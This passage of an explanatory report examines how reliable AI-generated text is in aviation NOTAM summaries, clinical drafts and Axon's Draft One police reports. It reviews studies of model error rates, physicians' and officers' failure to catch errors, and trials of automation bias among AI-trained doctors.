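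Plain-language rewrites can make this check easier. If every low-priority notice stays on the screen as one readable line, a pilot can scan the list and stop at anything odd. ForeFlight lets pilots collapse a notice to one line without removing it, which is better than moving it to an appendix that nobody opens. Its filters do remove notices from view, but the pilot chooses the filter and can know what it excludes. A pilot can inspect a rule such as "Hide obstacles more than ten miles from my route", whereas an instruction such as "Show me what matters" leaves the system to decide which notices to hide.

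Bruce Landsberg, a former vice-chairman of the NTSB, told AIN that basic filtering could probably remove 70% of the clutter in notices to pilots. For example, a pilot flying by day does not need to know about unlit obstacles that are too low and far away to hit.

### How accurately models read NOTAMs

Three research projects have tested language models on NOTAMs, and their scores are not comparable with one another.

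Dani and colleagues tested how well six models translate notices into English. Pilots and air traffic control experts translated 270 notices, 30 of each of nine types, and the researchers scored the models by how closely their wording matched the experts'. On a measure of matching four-word sequences, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4 scored 0.31 with the researchers' own method. A correct translation can use different words, so this score does not mean that GPT-4 got 69% of the notices wrong. Nor would a high score show that a translation was safe to rely on, because one wrong word can reverse its meaning. If a model wrote "open" instead of "closed" in "Runway 04/22 at Homer is closed from 12:00 to 23:59 UTC on 17 June 2026", 14 of the 15 words would still match. The researchers also scored whether names agreed, but the software they used for this could not recognise runway or taxiway names.

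Two projects led by Maoqi Liu and Quan Fang tested models on a task closer to what a pilot needs, filling in fields such as the runway and its status for each notice. Two expert dispatchers separately filled in the same fields, and a third settled their few disagreements.

*Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used 12,347 notices from 1,484 airports. It scored models with F1, which combines the share of a model's entries that were right with the share of the correct entries that it found. An entry counted only if it matched exactly. The best model scored 96.3% on landing aids, but 84.2% on runways and taxiways and 77.4% on airspace. A mistake about runways or airspace could do a lot of damage. The airspace notices were much longer than those on landing aids and had more rules for the model to follow.

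*NOTAM-Evolve*, by Liu, Fang and colleagues, gave a model credit for a notice only if every field was correct and in the right format. On 10,000 notices, a small model that the researchers had trained for the task averaged 76.2%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-4o and 82.8% for DeepSeek-R1. On runway notices, the small model scored highest, at 83.6%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 79.2% and GPT-4o at 77.0%. In one example of the task's difficulty, a notice closed the whole airport at Choiseul Bay in the Solomon Islands without mentioning its runway. Typical systems left the runway field blank, while the researchers' system looked up the airport and marked its runway as affected.

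The same project suggests a possible automated check. The system wrote five versions of each notice in different words, interpreted each one separately and took the majority answer, which raised the average from 72.1% to 76.2%. This helps when a model's answers vary, but the majority answer will still be wrong if the model misunderstands all five versions in the same way.

These percentages do not give an error rate for ClearNOTAMs. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, a model could lose the point for a notice over a misplaced comma that would not matter to a pilot. The models tested are also at least a generation behind the best ones now available, which would probably do better. The tests do show that accuracy varies widely by type of notice, so a company that published only one overall accuracy figure would leave out what pilots most need to know.

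*Knots* also measures omissions, which is rare. An expert went through 500 notices and marked useful information that the standard fields did not cover, such as snow or a restriction on certain aircraft. A single small model found 83% of it. A more elaborate system, in which several AI agents proposed and criticised entries, found 93%, so it missed about one item in 14. A fixed set of tags would also tend to miss information of this kind.

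Research on controllers' radio instructions to pilots offers a better way to score such mistakes. For *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers how serious it would be to miss each type of information, and turned their answers into weights. An ordinary weighted score lets the correct parts of an instruction make up for the wrong ones. The researchers' score instead raises 0.00001 to the power of the share of the weight that the model got wrong. If a model names the wrong controller to contact, about 8% of the weight, the ordinary score is 0.92 and theirs is 0.39. If it gets the altitude wrong, about 32% of the weight, the ordinary score is 0.68 and theirs is 0.02. Their score also agreed better with controllers' ratings of which outputs were acceptable. A similar score for NOTAM rewrites would stop a correct airport, date and time from making up for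 the wrong runway.

Neither ForeFlight nor The Weather Company gives an error rate in its launch material, and nobody appears to have published an independent error rate or a controlled trial with pilots for either product. The closest evidence is one unverified reader comment on iPad Pilot News' *ForeFlight Introduces ClearNOTAMs* (2026). The reader said the feature had mistranslated a notice about alternate minimums, the forecast weather required for a pilot to name an airport as a backup. The reader noticed because something did not look right, and said ForeFlight had acknowledged the error.

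An independent test would not be expensive. If experts checked a random sample of 600 summaries and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.5%. They would need a sample of that size for each type of notice. To tell whether the AI adds errors or removes them, they would also need to give pilots the coded notices and count how often the pilots misread them.

### Small error rates and long lists

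An error rate of 0.5% per notice adds up because pilots read dozens of notices. If errors are independent, about 26% of 60-notice lists contain at least one error (1 − 0.995^60), as do about 90% of 450-notice lists.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an AI that misreads a phrase will probably misread it wherever it appears. If errors always came in threes, only about 10% of 60-notice lists would contain any, but each of those lists would contain three.

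Most errors will also be in notices that don't affect the flight. Suppose three of the 60 notices matter. The chance of an error in at least one of them is then about 1.5%, or one flight in 67. A pilot who flies 100 times a year would encounter such an error once or twice a year, and not all of these errors would be dangerous. A pilot could therefore use the feature for months without seeing a serious mistake, but among thousands of pilots, some will encounter one every day.

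The calculation also suggests that a pilot who can identify the three important notices will avoid most of this risk by reading their official text carefully, which takes perhaps a minute.

### Which text should come first

One argument for making plain text the default is that an unread notice is also a hazard. One of Niles's readers, a pilot and former controller, said he had "basically avoided" NOTAMs because he found them hard to digest. A commenter on iPad Pilot News' *Can AI Brief Your Next Flight?* doubted that even 10% of pilots read every line. These are only reader comments, but they are consistent with the San Francisco crew's trouble with a long list.

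Suppose a pilot takes in 80% of the important notices when they are in code and 90% when they are in plain English. If the AI mistranslates 0.5% of them, the pilot still takes in about 89.6% correctly. The AI would have to get about 11% of the notices wrong to cancel the benefit. The 80% and 90% are invented, and a trial should measure the real rates, but a fairly modest gain in reading would outweigh a fairly large number of errors. An unread notice can also be as harmful as a wrong rewrite. A pilot who never reads about a closed runway will assume that it is open, just like one whose summary omits the closure.

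One reason to put the official text first is to help pilots learn to read it, since they can't check a summary against a source they don't understand. The pilots who gain most from a translation are the least able to check it, and someone who trains with plain English from the first lesson may never learn the code. ClearNOTAMs requires a more expensive subscription after the free trial, and ForeFlight's *ClearNOTAMs* (2026) notes that the summaries do not appear in the PDF version of the briefing, so users will still have to read raw NOTAMs at times, possibly at a bad moment.

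When the AI misreads a notice about a runway closure, everyone who relies on the summary gets the same wrong runway. Pilots may make more errors than the AI, but their errors are less likely to affect a whole airport's traffic at once, because others flying there will probably read the notice correctly, and somebody may mention the closure on the radio.

Plain text seems the better default for most notices, because many pilots would otherwise read very little, but it is a poor default for the few where a misreading could cause an accident. The app could automatically open the official text beside the summary for runway closures, approach procedures and airspace restrictions at the airports and along the route in the flight plan. It should select these notices by the subject code that many issuing offices attach to a NOTAM. If the AI selected them instead, mistaking a runway for a taxiway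 would also keep the official text closed. ForeFlight's option to reverse the default is useful for experienced pilots but, as with the hidden grades on sea charts, it will not help people who never find the setting.

### What to teach pilots to open

Users need some teaching to know when a summary is likely to be wrong, even if Vanmali's claim to AviationPros that Smart NOTAMs have "essentially no learning curve" is true of the controls. An instructor could do much of this teaching with the Homer notice, by giving students several rewrites of it, some correct and some with the errors in the table, and having them find the errors using the official text. The time errors deserve the most practice because they are the easiest to miss.

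Pilots should then learn to open the official text for:

- a closure of any runway or airport that they plan to use, including the backup airport;
- any change to an approach procedure or to the minimum weather for it;
- any restricted airspace near the route, with its times, heights and boundary;
- any notice that starts or ends within a few hours of when it would affect them, since this is where a mistake in converting UTC does harm;
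- any summary with no end time, or with a condition such as "except" or "unless" that seems incomplete.

In a list of 60 notices, a pilot might need to read six or eight carefully in the original, which would take two to three minutes. The summary is enough for a notice about a crane five miles from the airport, where a mistake would do almost no harm.

A pilot who uses a sorted list should also make a habit of searching the low-priority notices for the runways in the flight plan. A text search for "28L" takes a few seconds and does not depend on the AI's judgement of what is important. The pilot should search the official text, because the search would miss a summary that gave the wrong runway number. It would also miss a notice that closed the whole airport without naming a runway, like the one at Choiseul Bay, so the pilot should search for airport closures too.

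The captain at San Francisco had read the closure notice hours earlier and did not remember it on the approach. Crews should therefore review runway closures again shortly before landing, using the official text, and compare them with the runway they expect to see.

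## AI drafts that a clinician or police officer signs

In hospitals and police departments, AI text can become the official document, whereas a pilot who doubts an AI rewrite of a NOTAM can open the official notice beside it. An LLM drafts text from a medical record, a patient's message or a recording. A clinician or officer reads the draft, changes whatever seems wrong, and signs or sends it. A doctor at another hospital or a judge then reads it as the clinician's or officer's own account.

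A clinician's or officer's signature makes someone accountable for the text, which is one feature of higher-trust data, but it does not establish the text's error rate. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) notes that the Federation of State Medical Boards in the United States holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". That rule protects patients only if physicians can find the AI's mistakes.

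### Replies to patients

Patients in most US health systems can message their doctors through an online portal, and some systems now use an LLM to draft the replies. A simulation published in 2025 by Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in these drafts. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

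In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 (65%) missed each error, and on average the physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least a fifth must have edited each one and still left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

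All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made on their own. A physician who hadn't kept up with the vaccination guidance might have written the same outdated advice. The physicians also knew that no real patient would read the replies. On the other hand, errors were common in the test, at four in 18. Because of the prevalence effect, physicians using a product with rarer errors might miss a larger share of them.

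In a September 2026 study that Ashoo describes, junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information generated by GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. Detection was no better when the stakes were higher.

Physicians can ignore a draft and write their own reply, and in real clinics they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, including three live pilots in which clinicians initially used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. Ignoring or editing most drafts limits both the harm and the time saved. In another pilot, physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026)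 describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations, which also found that errors in drafts can slow physicians down.

The most dangerous drafts may contain no false statements. In an early test of GPT-4 on questions from cancer patients, 7.1% of the unedited replies could have put the patient at risk and 0.6% could have led to a death. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* reports that the most common reason was failure to tell the patient to get help urgently. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child in Biro's test had the same flaw. A physician who only checks whether each sentence about stomach viruses is true will not notice that the urgent warning is missing.

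### Discharge notes and recorded consultations

Physicians handled an invented fact much better in a study at a hospital in Seoul. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then edited AI drafts for the same cases an hour later. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32, although familiarity with the cases may explain some of the drop.

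The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invented detail, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented detail, and the least experienced one left it in.

To assess the omissions, the researchers checked 36 notes that the physicians had written without AI and found that 21 left out the same item as the draft. They inferred from this that the missing items were not critical to safety. That may be right, but physicians and the AI may also overlook the same things, in which case a physician's review is unlikely to restore them. The audit doesn't resolve this because the researchers did not count how often physicians added the missing items to the drafts.

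In this study, three other emergency physicians rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They scored the AI's unedited drafts above the manual notes for completeness and correctness. They also scored the unedited drafts slightly above the edited ones on both, though this difference disappeared when the researchers counted only the first rating of each case. Editing clearly improved only conciseness. The edited notes were closer in wording to the AI's drafts than to the physicians' own notes, so the next doctor to read one would mostly be reading the AI's words.

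AI scribes transcribe a recording of the consultation, and an LLM then turns the transcript into a note. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed 57 studies of AI scribes and related tools. They report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in notes, and omissions of relevant content in 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts.

Omissions outnumber inventions by more than the ratio of these percentages, because the omission rate applies to the transcript, which is much longer than the note. If a conversation of 100 sentences becomes a note of 20, the note will on average contain about 0.3 invented sentences and leave out about 3.5 relevant ones. In the review, 44% of inventions and 16.7% of omissions were classed as serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That makes 0.13 serious inventions and 0.58 serious omissions per note, or more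 than four serious omissions for each serious invention. The lengths are made up, and the ratio would be smaller for a shorter conversation or a longer note.

Reviewers can see an invented statement in the draft, but they can find an omission only by remembering the conversation or going back to the recording. A doctor who reads the note as the patient leaves has a fair chance of remembering. By evening, after 20 more patients, the chance is much lower, and some products delete the recording.

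Hospitals may also be tempted to have someone else review the drafts. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten junior doctors after simulated ward rounds with an AI scribe. One suggested that a single doctor could check and print all the notes while colleagues did urgent jobs. Another had noticed "axial dressing" written for "Aquacel dressing", which a doctor who had missed part of the round could still correct. But that doctor would have no way of knowing if the note had left out an allergy the patient mentioned.

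O'Kane and colleagues cite one case in which human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The software is meant to transcribe every word, so many of its mistakes are wrong words on the page. An LLM also leaves out some of what was said, and there is no reason to expect reviewers to catch those omissions at a similar rate.

### Letters in plain language

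Patients can't easily check a letter that puts their medical record into plain language, so they depend on the doctor's review. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, tested such letters at a cancer centre in Essen, Germany. An LLM rewrote the recommendations of a panel that chooses treatments using the genetics of each patient's tumour. Seven oncologists then looked for every error in 50 letters and found errors in 16% of the paragraphs.

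Of the 50 letters, 25 came from a prompt with only instructions, and five of these contained a critical error, meaning one that could harm the patient. The prompt for the other 25 also included passages by an expert as models of style. Those letters scored better on most automatic measures, which mainly compared them with expert-written letters, but ten of them contained a critical error. With so few letters, the increase could be due to chance. The most common errors also changed from language errors to factual ones. If these differences are real, the examples made the letters read better but made their mistakes more dangerous and harder to notice.

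The oncologists, who had been looking for errors, thought the letters would take little effort to correct. An error is usually quick to fix once someone has found it, but the study doesn't show how many errors a busy oncologist would find in routine review.

Pakull and colleagues count two kinds of omission in the letters: missing facts about the patient and missing explanations that a lay reader needs. Oncologists may find missing explanations especially hard to spot because they don't need them, so a lay reader should probably test the letters too.

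To catch omissions in any of these documents, the doctor could jot down the few points it must contain before opening the draft, such as a new medicine, an allergy, the date of the next appointment and the symptoms that should bring the patient back at once. The doctor would then look for each point in the draft. This would catch an omission only if the doctor had listed the missing point, and it would use up some of the time saved.

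### From body camera to police report

Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras in the United States, sells a tool called Draft One that writes the narrative part of a police report. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. When an officer stops recording, the system uploads and transcribes the audio, and five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the incident type, the charge severity and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The officer can also type or dictate further details, which the AI includes in the narrative.

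The AI drafts the report from the audio, not the video. If a man drops a bag behind a car and nobody mentions it, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. Axon warns officers about this and advises them to describe events aloud as they happen. That should reduce omissions, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the recording. An officer who says "he's reaching for something" is the source for that statement in the report and later checks it.

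Short replies can also lead to errors in a draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, raises the case of a suspect who says "yeah" only to show that he is listening. A draft might present that as agreement, or even as a confession. O'Kane and colleagues report that speech recognition often misheard or dropped sounds such as "mm-hm" in medical consultations, and that it made more errors with Black patients than with white ones. Draft One lets officers open the recording and transcript beside the draft, so they can check a "yeah" fairly quickly if they suspect that the draft misrepresents it.

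Draft One has several safeguards against careless review. The AI leaves a placeholder where the audio lacks necessary information, and the officer can't submit the report while any placeholder remains. Agencies can choose to have the software add obvious errors to the draft, such as a flying squirrel entering the scene (American Civil Liberties Union [ACLU], 2024). They can also require or recommend a minimum amount of editing. The officer must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and that it matches their recollection.

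Nobody appears to have published how many agencies turn on the planted errors or the minimum edit. The ACLU reports that Axon's chief executive conceded that agencies were giving the company "not-great feedback" about the planted errors. A bug also let officers bypass the safeguards at least three times, according to emails that EFF obtained.

Agencies can also limit the incidents for which officers may use the tool. Axon's launch material described a first phase restricted to minor incidents, though Criminal Legal News' *AI-Generated Police Reports Must Have Guardrails* points out that departments can later extend its use to felonies. EFF found from public records that the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, allows the tool only when there is no criminal charge. This restriction is sensible because an error that gets through review is less likely to put someone in jail.

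### What a required edit proves

Each of these safeguards provides evidence that the officer did something, but none shows that the officer compared the draft with what happened.

| Safeguard | What it shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | The officer filled or deleted a gap that the AI had marked | Gaps that the AI did not mark |
| Obvious error | The officer found one absurd sentence | Plausible errors and omissions |
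| Minimum edit | The officer changed some of the text | Errors in the rest of the text |
| Signed statement | The officer accepted responsibility | Any error the officer did not notice |

A minimum edit is weak evidence that the signer checked the draft. For each faulty draft in Biro's simulation, at least a fifth of the physicians made changes but left the error in, and a rule that required some editing could have let those replies through. A police officer could probably meet the requirement by replacing "stated" with "said" throughout.

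Planting an absurd sentence in the draft, such as one about a squirrel, is somewhat better, because the officer has to find it. But someone skimming the page will notice the squirrel and may still miss an error such as the wrong man holding the knife. Officers might also learn to look for the absurd sentence and stop reading once they have found it. The test images that baggage screening systems plant are more useful, because they look like real weapons.

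A police department could copy that approach by planting a plausible error, such as the wrong colour of car, that an officer can find only by checking the recording. It could also delete a true and important fact from the draft and see whether the officer puts it back. In both cases, the department would record whether the officer corrected the draft before first trying to submit it. After 100 tests of each kind, it would have a rough idea of how many errors and omissions its officers catch. It should run these tests in training, with old recordings, because the bug in Draft One's safeguards shows how a planted falsehood could end up in a real report.

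### Keeping the first draft

When EFF published its investigation in July 2025, Draft One did not keep the AI's original text after an officer copied the narrative into the report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon official argued that nobody expects officers to save every draft they write in a word processor.

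EFF replies that a word-processed document has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. This is the better argument, because if a report says that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", a defence lawyer needs to know whether the officer saw the gesture or the AI inferred it from the audio. Without the first draft, an officer caught in a lie can blame the AI, and an honest officer can't prove that the AI introduced a mistake. Axon could answer that it doesn't matter who wrote each sentence, because the officer signed the whole report and agreed to testify to it. That answer depends on reviewers reliably catching the AI's errors, and the medical studies suggest that they often don't.

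Some departments could not tell which reports had begun as AI drafts. Palm Beach County requires a footer that names Draft One, and a keyword search there found more than 3,000 AI-drafted reports from about four months. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, who did not require a footer, told EFF that they could not produce a list. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could find their AI reports until they turned the footer off. Axon was keeping its own record of which reports officers had drafted with the tool.

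California's SB 524 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written wholly or partly with AI must say so prominently and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it drew on. Utah requires a disclaimer and a check by the officer, EFF reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any narrative written with AI.

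Axon seems to have responded to the demand for drafts. Its 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that agencies can now keep the original text.

Comparing the AI's draft with the signed report will show which words the officer changed, but not whether the officer checked the sentences that stayed the same. The comparison also won't fully separate the officer's account from the AI's, because the officer can dictate or type details before the AI writes the draft, and Axon does not store those details. An agency that wants to know where a sentence came from should keep those details along with the draft.

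Even a clear label can get lost when someone quotes a paragraph of the report in another document. Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a State Senate press release that police narratives, including their errors, too often "become the default truth".

Patients have even less information to judge by. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, patients could not tell, for 76% of the messages, whether a person or an AI had written them. In another, people were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had helped to write it, which gives hospitals a reason not to mention the AI's help. An error in a medical record can also reach later AI systems. If the cases in Seoul had been live, the least experienced physician's note would have put a splint that nobody applied into the patient's record. An AI summary written a year later could then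 have cited that signed note as evidence of the splint.

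## Physicians trained in AI who then received wrong advice

Teaching physicians about AI is an obvious remedy if they miss errors in AI text. Researchers at three American hospitals came to this view after a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases and half of the physicians used ChatGPT Plus. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors' Diagnoses* reports a median score of 76.3% with the AI and 73.7% without it, while the AI alone scored more than 92%. Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, said the results probably meant "that we need formal training in how best to use AI".

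A group at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan, led by the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, has since run two trials with physicians who had received such training. In the first, the group gave some of the physicians access to an LLM, and in the second it put deliberate errors into the LLM's advice.

### The course and the first trial

The physicians in both trials had completed 20 hours of instruction on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS says the course also covered how to recognise the AI's errors. The entry rules for both trials required hands-on practice in prompting and evaluation. The trials' registrations contain no breakdown of the hours and no mention of practice on cases in which the AI was wrong.

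*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports the first trial, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Of the 60 physicians who took part, 58 finished. One group could use GPT-4o. The other could use the medical database PubMed, Google without its AI summaries, or anything else that wasn't an LLM. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

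The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a form on which physicians name three possible diagnoses, list findings for and against them, choose the most likely one and propose up to three next steps. Each part earns points, with partial credit for incomplete answers, so a physician who names the right disease but gives poor reasons loses marks.

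Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and those without it averaged 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, or about 83%. But physicians outperformed it in 31% of cases, and Qazi told the university that these cases involved red flags and contextual details that the AI seemed to have missed.

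The American physicians closed only about 14% of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI, gaining 2.6 of about 18 points, while the trained physicians in Pakistan closed about 70% of theirs. Training may explain the difference, but the physicians in Pakistan also started about 30 points lower, so they had more reason to defer to the AI, and the two trials used different models. Even a course that only persuaded physicians to accept more of the AI's advice would have raised scores, because the advice was usually good.

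### Errors in three of the six cases

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the second trial, which Qazi's group ran from June to August 2025 and *NEJM AI* later published. Each of the 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available for every case. The researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered.

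According to the registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. The physicians could ignore the AI and use conventional resources. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in, using the same kind of form as in the first trial.

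| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The unadjusted gaps between the groups are 11.6 and 14.4 points. The researchers' statistical adjustment made both noticeably larger but did not change the conclusion.

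In MedPath, a top diagnosis earned full marks if it was the most accurate answer, half marks if it was a reasonable alternative and none if it was wrong. The spread of the scores suggests that half marks were rare. If every physician finished all six cases, the group with unaltered advice got about 119 of 132 top diagnoses right, and the other group got about 100. If the roughly 19 extra mistakes all came from the 66 cases with flawed advice, that advice caused a wrong diagnosis in about 29% of them.

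The averages in the table understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the second group had sound advice. If physicians did equally well on those cases in both groups, the whole 14-point loss came from the other half and averaged 28 points per case there. And if the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT lost nothing, those who consulted it lost about 40 points per case.

Scores also varied much more in the group with flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). This could be because some physicians caught an error and lost nothing, while others accepted it and lost most of the marks for that case.

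The form should have helped the physicians catch errors, because it asked for findings *against* each diagnosis. Suppose a man has sudden chest pain, and his blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. The difference suggests a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. An AI recommendation ranks a heart attack first, listing the pain and his age in favour and a normal early blood test as the only finding against. These findings are accurate, but the list omits the difference in blood pressure. A physician who fills in the form from the recommendation will omit it too, and may give the man drugs that make the bleeding worse. To catch the error, the physician has to go back to the case and look for something the AI's diagnosis doesn't explain.

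### What the second trial can't show

Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that wrong advice still does harm after training, but not how much harm the training prevented. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or, say, 25.

A trial that measured the effect of training would need four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each with sound or flawed advice. It would also have to be much larger. If training cut the average loss from 21 points to 14, researchers would need about 240 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, judging by the precision of the Lahore result. *Trust or Verify* (2025), the second trial's registration in the AEA RCT Registry, lists a planned sample of 50.

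The second trial also had no group working without AI, and its scores are not directly comparable with those from the first. Physicians with ordinary GPT-4o advice scored 71.4% in the first trial and 84.9% in the second, so the second must have been easier in some way, perhaps because of its cases, its participants or the ready-made recommendations. Physicians who received flawed advice in the second trial scored 73.3%, compared with 42.6% for unaided physicians in the first, but this difference does not establish that an AI with errors in half its recommendations is better than none.

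In a rough comparison, access to the AI raised scores by 27.5 points per case in the first trial, and a wrong recommendation lowered them by about 28 in the second. On those figures, physicians like the ones in Lahore would gain on average even if the AI were wrong fairly often. The American physicians gained only 2.6 points from the AI. If a wrong recommendation lowered their scores by 28 points too, one extra error in every 11 cases would cancel their gain. Physicians who are already good at diagnosis can therefore tolerate fewer AI errors, and a hospital can't assume that a tool that helped less experienced doctors elsewhere will also help its specialists.

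The AI was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than in ordinary use. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, a loss of 28 points for each would lower the average score by 1.4 points instead of 14. But the prevalence effect might increase the loss per error. Physicians in the trial may have become suspicious after noticing one bad recommendation, whereas a physician whose AI has been right for months has no such warning.

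Newer models have replaced GPT-4o. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), the same group's protocol for a later trial of coloured signals, already refers to ChatGPT-5.1. The change of model matters less here than it would in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately. A better model should give wrong advice less often, but that doesn't make physicians better at recognising it.

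### Is the problem AI or wrong advice?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu replied to the trial in *NEJM AI* in 2026. They objected that wrong information from any source misleads people, and that uniform scepticism towards AI is the wrong lesson.

The trial compared wrong AI advice with right AI advice, so it can't show that physicians would have resisted the same mistake in a textbook or from a colleague. A third group could have received the same wrong advice under a senior consultant's name. If that group's scores had dropped as much, "automation bias" would be a misleading name for the effect. Some people suspect that an LLM's fluent, assured prose makes the problem worse, but Sánchez found no study that had tested this directly.

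Even if physicians trust the AI no more than they trust a colleague, they know less about when it is likely to be wrong. A doctor learns over the years that one radiologist is excellent at reading chest images and weaker on wrists. A doctor who started using an LLM last month doesn't have that experience, and an update may change the model before they gain it.

A study of skin disease provides figures on uniform scepticism that the Lahore trial doesn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an LLM's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

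| | Cases | What the physicians did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong at first, AI right | 171 | Took the AI's answer in 110 (64.3%) |
| Physician right at first, AI wrong | 48 | Kept their own answer in 31 (64.6%) |

Suppose a course made these physicians more suspicious of all AI advice, so that they rejected a quarter of the advice they would otherwise have taken, whether it was right or wrong. They would lose about 27 of their 110 corrections and keep about four of the 17 right answers they had given up after wrong advice. The course would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer did more than six times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one.

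So Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu seem to be right about uniform scepticism, at least for an AI this accurate. The AI was right in 78% of the disagreements that the table counts. Uniform scepticism would have helped if the AI had usually been wrong. But the Lahore result is a problem for anyone relying on a course to make AI safe. The physicians there needed to reject the advice in three cases and could safely use it in the other three, and after 20 hours of instruction they could not reliably tell which was which.

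### Medical students and the missing comparison

Medical schools have begun to teach AI use earlier. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise with 185 second-year students who had not yet started clinical training. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do. They then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot, ranked them again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

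Accuracy improved overall, mostly among students who had done badly at first. After using the chatbot, 65 students did better, 26 did worse and 94 scored the same, so more than a quarter of the students whose scores changed did worse.

Students whose accuracy rose or fell felt more influenced by the AI than students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better, so an instructor can't rely on asking them whether the AI helped. Students need to see the right answer and find out which of their changes were mistakes. Hayden and colleagues recommend following the case with a discussion led by teaching staff.

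Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise, like the Lahore trial, had no untrained group for comparison. It also used a single case, so the students who did worse may have done so only because of one awkward answer from the chatbot.

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned physicians to AI training or no training and then given both groups wrong advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* refers to recent work suggesting that LLMs may help more when users have AI-literacy training. The results of the American and Lahore trials also seem to fit this, but the trials differed in too many other ways to attribute the difference in results to the course.

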